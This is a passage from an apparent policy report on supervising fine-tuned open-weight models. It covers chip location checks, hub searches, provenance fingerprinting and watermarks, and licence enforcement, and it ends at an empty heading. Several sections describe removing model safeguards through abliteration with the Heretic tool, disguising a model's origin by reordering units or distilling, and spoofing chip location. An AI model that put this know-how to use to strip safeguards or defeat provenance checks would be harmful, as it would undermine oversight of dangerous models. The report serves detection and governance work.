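For countries with few chips of their own, the deciding question may be who controls the keys. Gomes defends open weights largely because they let such countries adapt AI to their needs without depending on foreign cloud companies. If Washington or Beijing held the keys, these countries would depend on foreign permission instead. Gomes proposes that regional authorities check the chips, but this would help only if those authorities could also approve uses that the larger powers disliked.

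### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Chip controls have made most progress on a simpler question, which is where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds to come back, then

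distance ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2 kilometres.

A reply within one millisecond puts the chip at most 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to another machine. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

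Verifying a chip's location needs little new equipment. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a firmware update would be enough, and fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that such a system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration on H100s. However, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking doesn't fit how companies build, deploy and move chips.

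CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, takes a middle position on location checks. It concludes that they would produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" but have significant shortcomings, and that inspectors would have to follow up the leads in person. To avoid conflicts of interest, it recommends that a trusted third party, certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, run the servers for the checks. This party would be independent of both chip makers and chip owners, but its job would be to find smuggled chips rather than to supervise fine-tuning.

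The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some such check compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible methods. The office expects the Bureau to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, costing $12 million up to 2031. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) criticises the committee's version for giving the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also criticises the call for "periodic" audits, arguing that only surprise visits would stop owners from moving chips beforehand.

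The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Negotiators were then considering whether to add this bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want to include in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

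Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and the Bureau's audits draw on its records. Nvidia announced the requirement on 30 November without giving a start date. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

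None of these measures would stop a fine-tuning run, because a chip can train a dangerous derivative even when it is where it should be. Operating licences could later build on a register of chips and regular check-ins, but the bill's supporters have promised not to go that far. *The Chip Security Act*, a page defending the bill, quotes wording from before the committee's vote. Under that wording, the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A licence that stops a chip when it expires is such a mechanism.

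## Finding modified models after they have been published

None of the methods described so far would help with a modified model that somebody made last year on an old server. If the maker published it, though, a supervisor could search the sites where people share models, work out which original each suspicious model came from, test what it does, and ask the site to take down the dangerous ones. This requires no new chips and no cooperation from whoever modified the model, but other people may have copied a model before anyone tests it.

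Published modified models deserve attention because one skilled team can supply many unskilled users. Tse and colleagues point out that people with few resources don't have to make difficult changes themselves. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and release the result for anyone to run.

### What there is to search

Hugging Face's *Models*, the main listing on the largest hub, showed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. Users added about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of the year, or about 6,600 a day, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's own figures. A repository is a folder for one model, dataset or demonstration program, so not all of these were models.

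When Hugging Face (2026) analysed its hub in March, about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A supervisor could therefore cover much of the use by testing the few hundred most popular models, but would miss a dangerous model that few people downloaded.

Nobody knows exactly how many of the models are derivatives. In August 2026, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that people had made more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in a report that month, as quoted by Constellation Research. The difference may come partly from different definitions of a derivative. In March, Hugging Face's figure for Qwen was 113,000, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.

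The hub also depends on uploaders to say which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these declarations to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 5 were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized, which makes the file smaller by storing the weights less precisely. A third of the 1.86 million models had no descriptive page, and licence terms often became looser from parent to child. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites another survey, of 1.82 million models, in which 96% had at least one important field missing or wrong.

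Downloads give a rough idea of how much modified models matter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributed 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models given more of the kind of training used to build the original, and 4% to quantized copies.

### Models published without safeguards

The security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models, usually advertised as "uncensored", whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Its report *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies of such models.

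Many of the makers used abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppresses it. Heretic, a free tool released in late 2025, lets people do this with a single command. People published about 89 uncensored originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Abliteration doesn't involve fine-tuning on harmful examples, so a supervisor who watches only for training runs could miss it, but a search of published models can find the modified model regardless of how it was made.

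These counts are rough. 10a Labs searched mainly by keyword and by following known producers, so it could have missed a model with an innocent name from an unknown account. GPT-5 then sorted the results, and nobody measured its error rate. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on the hub, or less than 2%.

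A derivative that its maker keeps private won't appear in any of these figures. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that an organisation can download a model once, keep it on its own servers and never use the public version again, so even a large deployment counts as one download. The hub has no record of any later fine-tuning. 10a Labs also left out private repositories, direct-download sites and ModelScope, a large Chinese hub.

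Tse and colleagues suggest that developers watch for indirect signs of what they can't see. For example, abuse of a comparable closed service may show what people are doing with downloaded models. This might reveal a type of misuse, but it is unlikely to lead developers to a particular modified model.

### Comparing weights

A publisher may omit or misstate which model theirs was derived from, so a supervisor needs a provenance test, which checks whether one model came from another. The most direct test compares the two models' weights. A hub can do this for every model it hosts, but it isn't possible for a model available only through a service.

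Take one table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. If two developers trained their models independently, the numbers in matching positions should be almost unrelated. For n pairs of unrelated numbers, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about

1/√n = 1/8,192 ≈ 0.00012.

Even a correlation of 0.01 would be 82 times the typical chance value. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little, so a derivative's correlation with its parent stays close to 1. Real weights are not perfectly random, so false alarms are more likely than this calculation suggests, but the margin for error is large.

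Ordinary fine-tuning and quantization don't hide a model's origin from this test, but deliberate disguise can. Reordering the model's internal units, which defeats a hash check, also moves the weights out of their matching positions. An examiner can try to match the units again, so the modifier may need to combine several tricks. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that people can get around tests of a model's "heritage" with some effort. Distillation defeats weight comparison altogether because it produces a separate model with its own weights.

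### Comparing outputs

When a suspect model is available only through a service, the examiner can only send it questions and study the answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the examiner also has full access to the base model's weights. The examiner finds a distinctive behaviour in the base model and checks whether the suspect shares it.

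Earlier tests of this kind often relied on exact wording, which can change when someone fine-tunes the model or just changes its standing instructions. *Stemma* (2026) presents a method that sorts a model's answers into a limited set of decisions and ignores how they are phrased. A derivative tends to make the same decisions as its parent on the same kinds of input, while an independently trained model is less likely to. In the researchers' tests, the method distinguished related from unrelated models more consistently than existing methods, across several model families and types of modification.

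Some derivatives have more than one parent, because people merge models by combining their weights. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore produces a list of likely relatives instead of a single best match. The examiner chooses the error rate in advance. If it is 5%, the list should include all the true relatives among the candidates at least 95% of the time. The list could still include unrelated models, because the guarantee only covers missed relatives, so a supervisor should treat the result as a lead.

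*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the original model's training examples. This order is normally random, and later examples leave stronger traces in the model than earlier ones. The examiner measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each example. If the probabilities tend to rise with the examples' position in the original order, the suspect model almost certainly descends from the original, because that order could not have influenced an independently trained model.

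Because the order was random, the examiner can calculate how often a match that strong would occur by chance, and can require odds of, say, one in a million before accusing anyone. But the examiner needs the developer's training records, which few developers publish. Further training should also gradually weaken the signal, since new examples obscure the traces of old ones. If the examiner has only text that the suspect model produced, another version of the test looks for phrases in it that overlap with the training examples.

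### Fingerprints and watermarks planted before release

Before release, a developer can make a model easier to recognise, for example by training it to memorise a secret such as a random string of 64 ones and zeros. The examiner then asks the suspect model to complete the string. An unrelated model guessing at random would be right about once in 18 billion billion attempts (2⁶⁴), so false alarms are practically impossible while the string stays secret.

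Missed derivatives are more likely. Further training can make the model forget the string, and a modifier who discovers it can train the model to answer differently. They could also plant the string in an unrelated model to mislead investigators. Tse and colleagues consider such fingerprints harder to maintain in open-weight models than in models offered as a service. Fingerprints also don't help with models that developers have already released without them.

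A weight watermark is a pattern in a model's weights. For example, the developer could use a secret key to decide whether to push each weight slightly up or down. Someone with the key and the suspect's weights can check whether the pattern is still there. Each change is too small to notice, but even a faint pattern is detectable across 67 million weights, for the same reason that a small correlation is detectable when comparing weights. Light fine-tuning shouldn't erase the pattern, because the training has nothing to do with the key. However, heavier changes to the model can damage it, and anyone who obtains the key can subtract it.

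The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though careful criminals wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle is probably getting the techniques built into the hubs. That seems right, because a hub could run a weight comparison on every upload, while a supervisor without the hub's help would have to download millions of files.

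### Testing millions of models

A provenance test shows only where a model came from. To find out whether it is dangerous, the supervisor has to test its behaviour. The computing cost would be modest. If a short test took ten minutes on one H100 at $4 an hour, testing all 3.2 million models would cost about $2.1 million. The largest models would need more chips, but most downloads are of small models.

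False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a hub has 2 million models, of which 2,000 are the dangerous derivatives the supervisor wants to find. The test catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- dangerous models flagged: 2,000 × 0.95 = 1,900
- harmless models flagged: 1,998,000 × 0.01 = 19,980

The supervisor ends up with about 21,900 flagged models. If the hub removed them all, it would take down more than ten harmless models for every dangerous one. Spending a day checking each model would take one expert about 100 years of working time. The test would still have missed 100 dangerous models.

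Provenance tests can narrow the search. Suppose the supervisor knows that all 2,000 dangerous derivatives come from a few very capable models, which have 100,000 descendants on the hub. Testing only those descendants would produce 980 false alarms instead of 19,980, and 66% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

A second test would help too. If it had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, applying it to the original 21,900 would leave about 2,000 models, 90% of them dangerous. In practice, the two tests would probably make some of the same mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a model that teaches computer security, and both might miss a model modified to behave harmfully only when given a secret phrase.

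The supervisor also has to decide what counts as dangerous. 10a Labs cites a study of 8,608 uncensored models in which the models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so even a model advertised as having no safeguards may refuse some of them.

### What a hub does with a flagged model

Except for the few kinds of model that criminal law covers, a supervisor without legal powers can only ask the hub to act. The hub can add a warning label to the model, require people to apply for access, or remove it.

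Hugging Face seems to act on relatively few uncensored models, and it evidently doesn't remove a model just for lacking safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that it had flagged 1,916 of the 11,598 uncensored models (16.5%) as violating its content policy. It marked these as not suitable for all audiences, which warns visitors but leaves the model online. In late October 2026, three of the first 21 models on its trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, and two of those showed about 2 million downloads each.

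A request to remove a model would be more convincing if it were based on what the model can do than on the word "uncensored" in its name, because uncensored models can have legitimate uses. 10a Labs examined 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, including tools for writing malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous, since people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. Guardrails can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated a break-in to its own systems.

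### Removing a model that others have copied

Removing models from a hub may achieve little. An account called Triangle104, which specialised in repackaging uncensored models, had published 936 compressed versions, or 11% of all those 10a Labs found. After 10a Labs had collected its data, the account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't say whether the hub or the owner removed them, but it reports that copies persist elsewhere.

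Removing the original model is no more effective, because copies remain. One producer, huihui-ai, had published 192 uncensored originals, and other accounts had made about 1,800 compressed copies of them, or roughly nine each. If a model exists in ten places and each removal request has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of removing all ten is 35%, not counting copies on people's own computers.

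10a Labs suggests that supply is most concentrated among the accounts that repackage the models, since three of them produced 52% of the compressed copies. Acting against those three would affect more models than acting against any three producers. But it could also affect many models that are not uncensored. One of the three accounts, RichardErkhov, had converted more than 26,000 models, of which only about 6% were uncensored. Others could also take over the work, because the conversion tools are freely available.

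A hub could at least stop people from re-uploading a removed model by keeping a copy of its weights and comparing new uploads against it. This would work even if someone compressed the model, which changes the file's hash but mostly just rounds the weights. A supervisor could pass the same information to other hubs, which would otherwise have to find the model themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute says that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread. 10a Labs has some indirect evidence for this. The number of new GitHub programs using uncensored models began to rise quickly in mid-2025, before Heretic made such models much more plentiful. The rise coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that lets people download and run a model with one command. Of the programs 10a Labs examined, 43% mentioned Ollama and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

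If people use a model more when it is easy to get, removing a dangerous model from the most convenient places should reduce casual misuse, even though copies survive. The timing alone doesn't prove this, and someone determined to find the model probably still would.

### What nobody measures

To find out whether removals reduce harm, a supervisor would need to know what people do with the models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) explains why this information is scarce. The report (NIST AI 800-4), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It collects experts' views on monitoring AI systems of all kinds, but doesn't measure how common the problems are.

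The report finds that the downstream effects of open-weight models are hard to track. It also finds that organisations do little to track violations of their terms of service. One participant said many weren't checking whether people had fine-tuned models to produce child sexual abuse material. Developers also publish little about what they do when they discover a violation.

Records of harm are patchy too. AI incident databases use different criteria, and participants complained that monitoring depends too much on what reaches the news. A supervisor who had a dangerous modified model removed would therefore struggle to show that the removal had reduced harm.

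The accuracy of the tests may also be hard to establish. Participants in the workshops described a shortage of reliable labelled data for checking AI systems in use. To know that a test catches 95% of dangerous modified models, a supervisor needs a collection of models that experts have classified correctly, and must update it as people change how they modify models.

Rao and colleagues leave open who should do the monitoring and who can act on the findings. They also quote a participant who said that third-party evaluations are often "one-off events". A single scan of Hugging Face would soon be out of date, so a supervisor would need permanent funding and continuing access to the site.

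## Licence conditions and the record of software licensing

A supervisor who finds a dangerous derivative on a hub can usually only ask the hub to remove it. Developers can act earlier by attaching licence conditions to the weights before release. In principle, those conditions could give an outside body rights over everyone who later fine-tunes the model. Software companies have long used licences to inspect their customers' computers, and volunteers have used them to sue manufacturers.

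### What a licence could require

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, such as copying a program. The owner can make this permission conditional. A licence meant to create supervision would need most of these terms:

- limits on use, usually set out in an acceptable use policy (AUP)
- a duty to attach the same terms to every derivative
- a duty to report each derivative to a named body
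- a right for that body to inspect the derivative, and perhaps the training data
- termination, which ends the permission of anyone who breaks the other terms

Under such a licence, a hospital that fine-tuned a model would register the derivative with the supervisor, submit it for testing and keep its training records for inspection. If the hospital refused, it would lose the right to use the model. The scheme would need no new chips and no new law. But it would work only on people who obey the licence or can be sued, because the weights run just as well without permission.

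### What current licences require

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) limits how the model may be used and incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include a copy of the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". The naming rule would help a supervisor find derivatives on a model hub, at least those from modifiers who follow it. Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the files. However, modifiers don't have to tell Meta about their derivatives, and Meta has no right to inspect them. The policy asks people to report violations, so Meta depends largely on these reports.

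Responsible AI licences (RAIL) apply the same idea to models from many developers. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed restricting harmful uses through licences because the legal framework already existed, but acknowledged that such terms are hard to enforce. The licence for BLOOM, an early open-weight language model, prohibits uses such as surveillance and disinformation, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) cites a study in which the share of models with these licences rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. Tools for checking compliance did not develop as quickly, as the paper's title suggests.

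Google publishes a separate Prohibited Use Policy for its Gemma models. The Gemma terms of use require anyone who distributes a derivative to impose the same restrictions on the next user, and RAIL licences generally do the same. Google and many developers who use RAIL licences also reserve a right to restrict misuse remotely, although they have no way to access a copy stored on someone else's computer.

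The licence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 expressly permits fine-tuning, and its only use policy is a duty to obey the law. Its other conditions mostly protect Moonshot's business. If a company sells access to language models or fine-tuning, and its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 had only the display rule, as the software developer Willison (2026) recounts. Moonshot has therefore tightened its terms, but not to supervise people who modify its models.

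The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, written for ordinary software, let people use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose if they keep certain notices. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can therefore run it on isolated, classified systems without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI.

None of these licences requires someone who modifies a model to report the derivative or gives an outside body the right to audit it. The closest provision is the security review in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, but Z.ai itself controls that review.

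### Permissive licences and use policies

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It found that 425 of them (85%) stated a licence, but only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences covered 307 models (61.4%), 223 of which used Apache 2.0.

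A developer can't easily fix this by publishing an AUP next to a permissive licence. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for one, because it grants broad rights unconditionally and lists everything a distributor has to do. A separate list of forbidden uses on the developer's website conflicts with the licence, and the licence will often prevail. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the model cards (the descriptive pages on the hub) nor the licences mention it. Someone trying to enforce the policy would therefore struggle to show that a modifier had ever seen it.

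The other 75 models stated no licence. If copyright protects their weights, nobody has permission to modify them, and if it doesn't, nobody needs permission. Either way, a supervisor has no licence conditions to check.

Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, with an acceptable use policy and explicit rules on distillation. They accept that developers would find it hard to detect violations and expensive to sue, so they would also rely on users acknowledging the rules before downloading a model, on reports from the community, and on hubs removing models that people repeatedly misuse. They mention third-party audits only as a voluntary check on model cards.

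### How restrictions disappear

Even a strict licence reaches later users only if everyone who modifies the model passes it on. A fine-tuned model keeps the original's abilities, but the licence is a separate text that whoever did the fine-tuning has to attach again.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this fails. They took a snapshot of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025. From uploaders' declarations, model cards and repository names, they extracted 1,033,781 links between a model and another made from it. They then used a program to search the licences for language restricting harmful uses, and checked the program against 200 licences that a person and a language model had classified. Of the licences the program flagged, 96% contained such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of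 the licences that contained them.

Xu and colleagues started from 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 of their descendants through up to ten steps of fine-tuning, merging, compression or other changes. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, four more steps reduce the share to about an eighth of its earlier level.

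A missing restriction doesn't always leave the position unclear, so Xu and colleagues also measured how often public information was good enough to judge which terms applied. They called a model undecidable if its own licence information was missing, or if the licences of the models behind it were missing or in conflict. The share that was not undecidable is

D(h) = 1 − M(h) − A(h),

where M is the share with missing evidence and A is the share with ambiguous evidence, h steps from the original. D was 38% after one step, partly recovered over the next three, and then fell to 26% after six steps and 9% after seven. Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon", because it is the first point at which fewer than a fifth of the models can be audited.

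Of the models one step from the original, 62% were already undecidable, although the term could suggest that auditing works well for six generations. The 62% figure is probably the more important result for a supervisor, since the first few steps contain the most models.

Licensing seems particularly weak for models made with adapters. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found that 56.67% of them had no stated licence. Developers who build models into applications often leave out the licence terms too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) followed 2,104 links from properly licensed models to applications and found that only 121 applications (5.75%) kept the model's copyright notice. Keeping the notice takes almost no effort, so these developers seem unlikely to comply voluntarily with reporting and audit duties.

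Xu and colleagues compared models with software packages on PyPI, the main public collection for the programming language Python. They followed packages that depend on software under a strict licence and scored each package's own licence from 0 (fully permissive) to 1 (strict). The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then levelled off. A Python package won't install properly unless it lists the packages it needs in machine-readable form, whereas a derivative model works even if its page never mentions the original. The comparison is loose because the study measures different things for models and packages.

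A hub could repair some of this. Xu and colleagues first simulated a hub filling in missing licences from a model's ancestors. The horizon didn't move until the hub had done this for more than half of the affected models, because many belonged to families in which no ancestor stated any usable terms. It moved sooner when the hub required every model to have a licence and treated a model as restricted if no ancestor's terms were known. Applying this rule to 75% of the affected models moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, although results varied widely between simulations. The rule would also restrict some models whose makers never wanted restrictions.

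All of this concerns what is visible on one hub. Xu and colleagues point out that a legal duty still applies when whoever modifies a model fails to mention it, but many of these duties may never have existed.

### Doubtful copyright in weights

An open-source licence gets most of its force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is illegal, so a user who rejects the licence has no right to the program. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in the United States, because it covers only human expression. Developers select the data and the method, but a training program sets the weights. US law also excludes procedures and methods of operation from copyright, and a set of weights resembles a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

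Henderson and Lemley reject the comparison between weights and compiled programs, which copyright covers even though no human can read them, because a compiler produces those programs from code a person wrote. Developers also have good reason not to seek copyright by telling a court that their weights are a compressed copy of training data they selected, since copyright owners who sue AI companies argue that a model is a copy of its training data. The software that runs a model may well be protected, but a modifier can easily use other software. No court has settled whether copyright protects weights, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reports no consensus on whether the usual open-source licences can govern them.

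It is also unclear which models a licence covers. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines Central Kurdish speech models that inherited non-commercial terms partly from the weights they started from, even though the accompanying code had an MIT licence. It is unsettled whether a converted copy of such a model counts as a "derivative". Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether Kimi K2's terms would apply to someone who used the model only to clean another model's training data.

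### Who has agreed to the terms

Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on contract law, which requires some form of agreement. US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button, but are much more sceptical of terms available only through a link on a page. Meta asks people to accept its licence before they download Llama from the official source, so its contract with those people is probably valid. But Henderson and Lemley note that others regularly re-upload the models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may never have agreed to anything. The Llama licence also states that using the model counts as agreement, but that clause is unlikely to bind a person who never saw it.

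*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises owners to combine the licence with contracts or gated access if they need later users to comply. That would give a supervisor a list of people who had agreed to an audit. But if one of them leaked the weights, the people who received the copy would not be bound by any contract.

A court can refuse to enforce even a valid contract if it conflicts with copyright law. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had copied public posts. The judge ruled that X was using its terms of service to create a private copyright system over material it didn't own. Other US courts have been more willing to enforce such contracts, so the outcome may depend on where the developer sues.

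Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to be easier to enforce than most terms, because a ban on impersonating people, for example, protects something other than control over copying. They expect terms about copying, modification or the names of derivatives to be harder to enforce. This is a problem for supervision, because a court might enforce a rule against using a model for fraud but strike down a rule requiring approval before anyone fine-tunes it.

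### Who can sue, and for what

A supervisor would normally have no right to sue over a breach. Under US copyright law, that right belongs to the owner or someone with exclusive rights. Under contract law, it belongs to the parties and sometimes to an outsider the contract was meant to benefit. A developer could name the supervisor as an intended beneficiary, but none of the licences described above does so.

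Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts, but that none had tried to enforce its model terms by seeking damages or a court order. An earlier draft (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model whose terms would prohibit making intimate images of people without their consent. Many people have used it for that, yet no developer sued them. In August 2024 a public authority, the San Francisco City Attorney, sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make such images.

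The available remedies partly explain the lack of lawsuits. Contract damages normally cover the developer's own losses, which may be small if it gave the model away. A court could order the modifier to stop using a derivative, but by then the harm may have occurred and other people may have copies. Termination under the Llama licence is also a weak remedy, because it relies on the person who broke the agreement to delete the files.

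California's AI Transparency Act requires some developers to make it a licence condition that licensees preserve a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed this ability, but the Act gives developers no new way to find out.

### Court cases over free software

Free software licences once faced similar doubts, but the courts supported them. Robert Jacobsen led a group of volunteers who wrote software for controlling model railways. They gave it away under a licence that required anyone distributing a changed version to credit the authors and describe the changes. Matthew Katzer's company, which sold competing software, used some of the group's files without meeting those conditions.

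In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that Katzer could have infringed copyright by ignoring the terms of Jacobsen's software licence. A lower court had treated this as at most a breach of contract. The licence gave permission "provided that" users met its terms, so someone who ignored them had no permission. The ruling made it easier for Jacobsen to seek an order against further distribution, without having to prove a loss of sales. Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

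The Jacobsen ruling would help a developer whose licence made supervision a condition of using the weights, but only if copyright covers the weights. Nobody disputed that copyright covered Jacobsen's files.

Most other cases have involved the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone change and distribute a program, provided they offer the source code to those who receive it. In 2004 Harald Welte, a programmer who had worked on the Linux firewall, won a court order in Munich against Sitecom, which was selling routers containing his code without following the licence. In the United States, the non-profit Software Freedom Conservancy and a developer of BusyBox, a collection of small programs, sued several electronics companies. One of them, Westinghouse Digital Electronics, stopped defending itself, and in 2010 a court ordered it to pay $90,000 in damages and about $47,700 in legal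 costs.

A settlement with Cisco gave an outside organisation something closer to continuing supervision of a large company's use of freely available software. The Free Software Foundation, a non-profit that owns the copyright in many GPL programs, sued Cisco in 2008 over its Linksys routers. Under the 2009 settlement, Cisco appointed a director to oversee licence compliance at Linksys and report regularly to the foundation. But the foundation owned the copyright, and Cisco agreed to the reports only after being sued.

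The Software Freedom Conservancy has also tried to enforce the GPL without relying on copyright ownership. In 2021 it sued the television maker Vizio as a buyer of its televisions, arguing that the GPL is a contract meant to benefit people who receive the software. In December 2023 a California judge refused to dismiss the claim before trial. If courts accept the argument, people affected by a model licence might be able to enforce it even if the developer won't, as long as the licence promises them something.

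GPL enforcers can also find violations fairly easily. Anyone can buy a router, look for known code inside it and ask the manufacturer for the source. The manufacturer has a known address and wants to keep selling its product, so a threat to stop sales is serious. A provenance test could similarly help detect when somebody has published a derived model without the required licence. It can't reveal a private derivative, or show that someone is using a published one for a forbidden purpose.

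### Software audits

Business software licences include audit rights that model licences lack. Oracle's standard terms, for example, have allowed it to audit a customer's use of its programs on 45 days' notice. The vendor or an accounting firm compares what the customer has installed with what it has paid for, and the customer buys any missing licences.

The sums can be large. SAP, which makes business management software, claimed about £54.5 million from the drinks company Diageo because Diageo's sales staff and customers had used SAP's software indirectly through other programs. In 2017 the High Court in London ruled that Diageo owed additional fees and left the amount to be decided later.

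The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry body, pursues unlicensed software use on behalf of many vendors. It relies heavily on tips from employees and has offered rewards of up to $1 million in the United States. This approach may be useful for supervising fine-tuning, because outsiders can't see a fine-tuned model that a company keeps on its own servers, but the company's staff can. However, the BSA represents the vendors, so it lacks the independence a third-party supervisor would need.

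Software vendors keep auditing customers because audits recover unpaid fees. The customers have also signed a contract and usually want to keep receiving updates and support. A developer who gives model weights away has no fees to recover, and a modifier who already has the weights may need nothing more from the developer. Somebody would therefore have to pay for audits of fine-tuning out of concern for safety alone.

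### Llama and the Chinese military

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had built a military tool called ChatBIT from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. They described the tool in a paper published that June.

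Meta's policy forbade military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised. But it had no practical way to stop the researchers. An order to delete the model would have been hard to enforce against a Chinese military institute, and an auditor probably would not have got in. Henderson and Lemley reported the following year that no developer had gone to court over its terms.

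The case differs from the software cases in almost every important way. The users were identifiable, but they had no product whose sale an American court could stop. Meta had lost no licence fees. The public learned of the derivative because its makers wrote about it, and they could have kept it secret. A better-drafted licence would have changed none of this. Governments have stronger tools against foreign military users, such as export licences, but those are a different kind of permission from a developer's licence.

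Within days of the report, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security, making an exception to its acceptable use policy. A supervisor that enforced a developer's acceptable use policy would therefore be relying on rules that the developer could waive or change at any time.

### Agreements with large hosts

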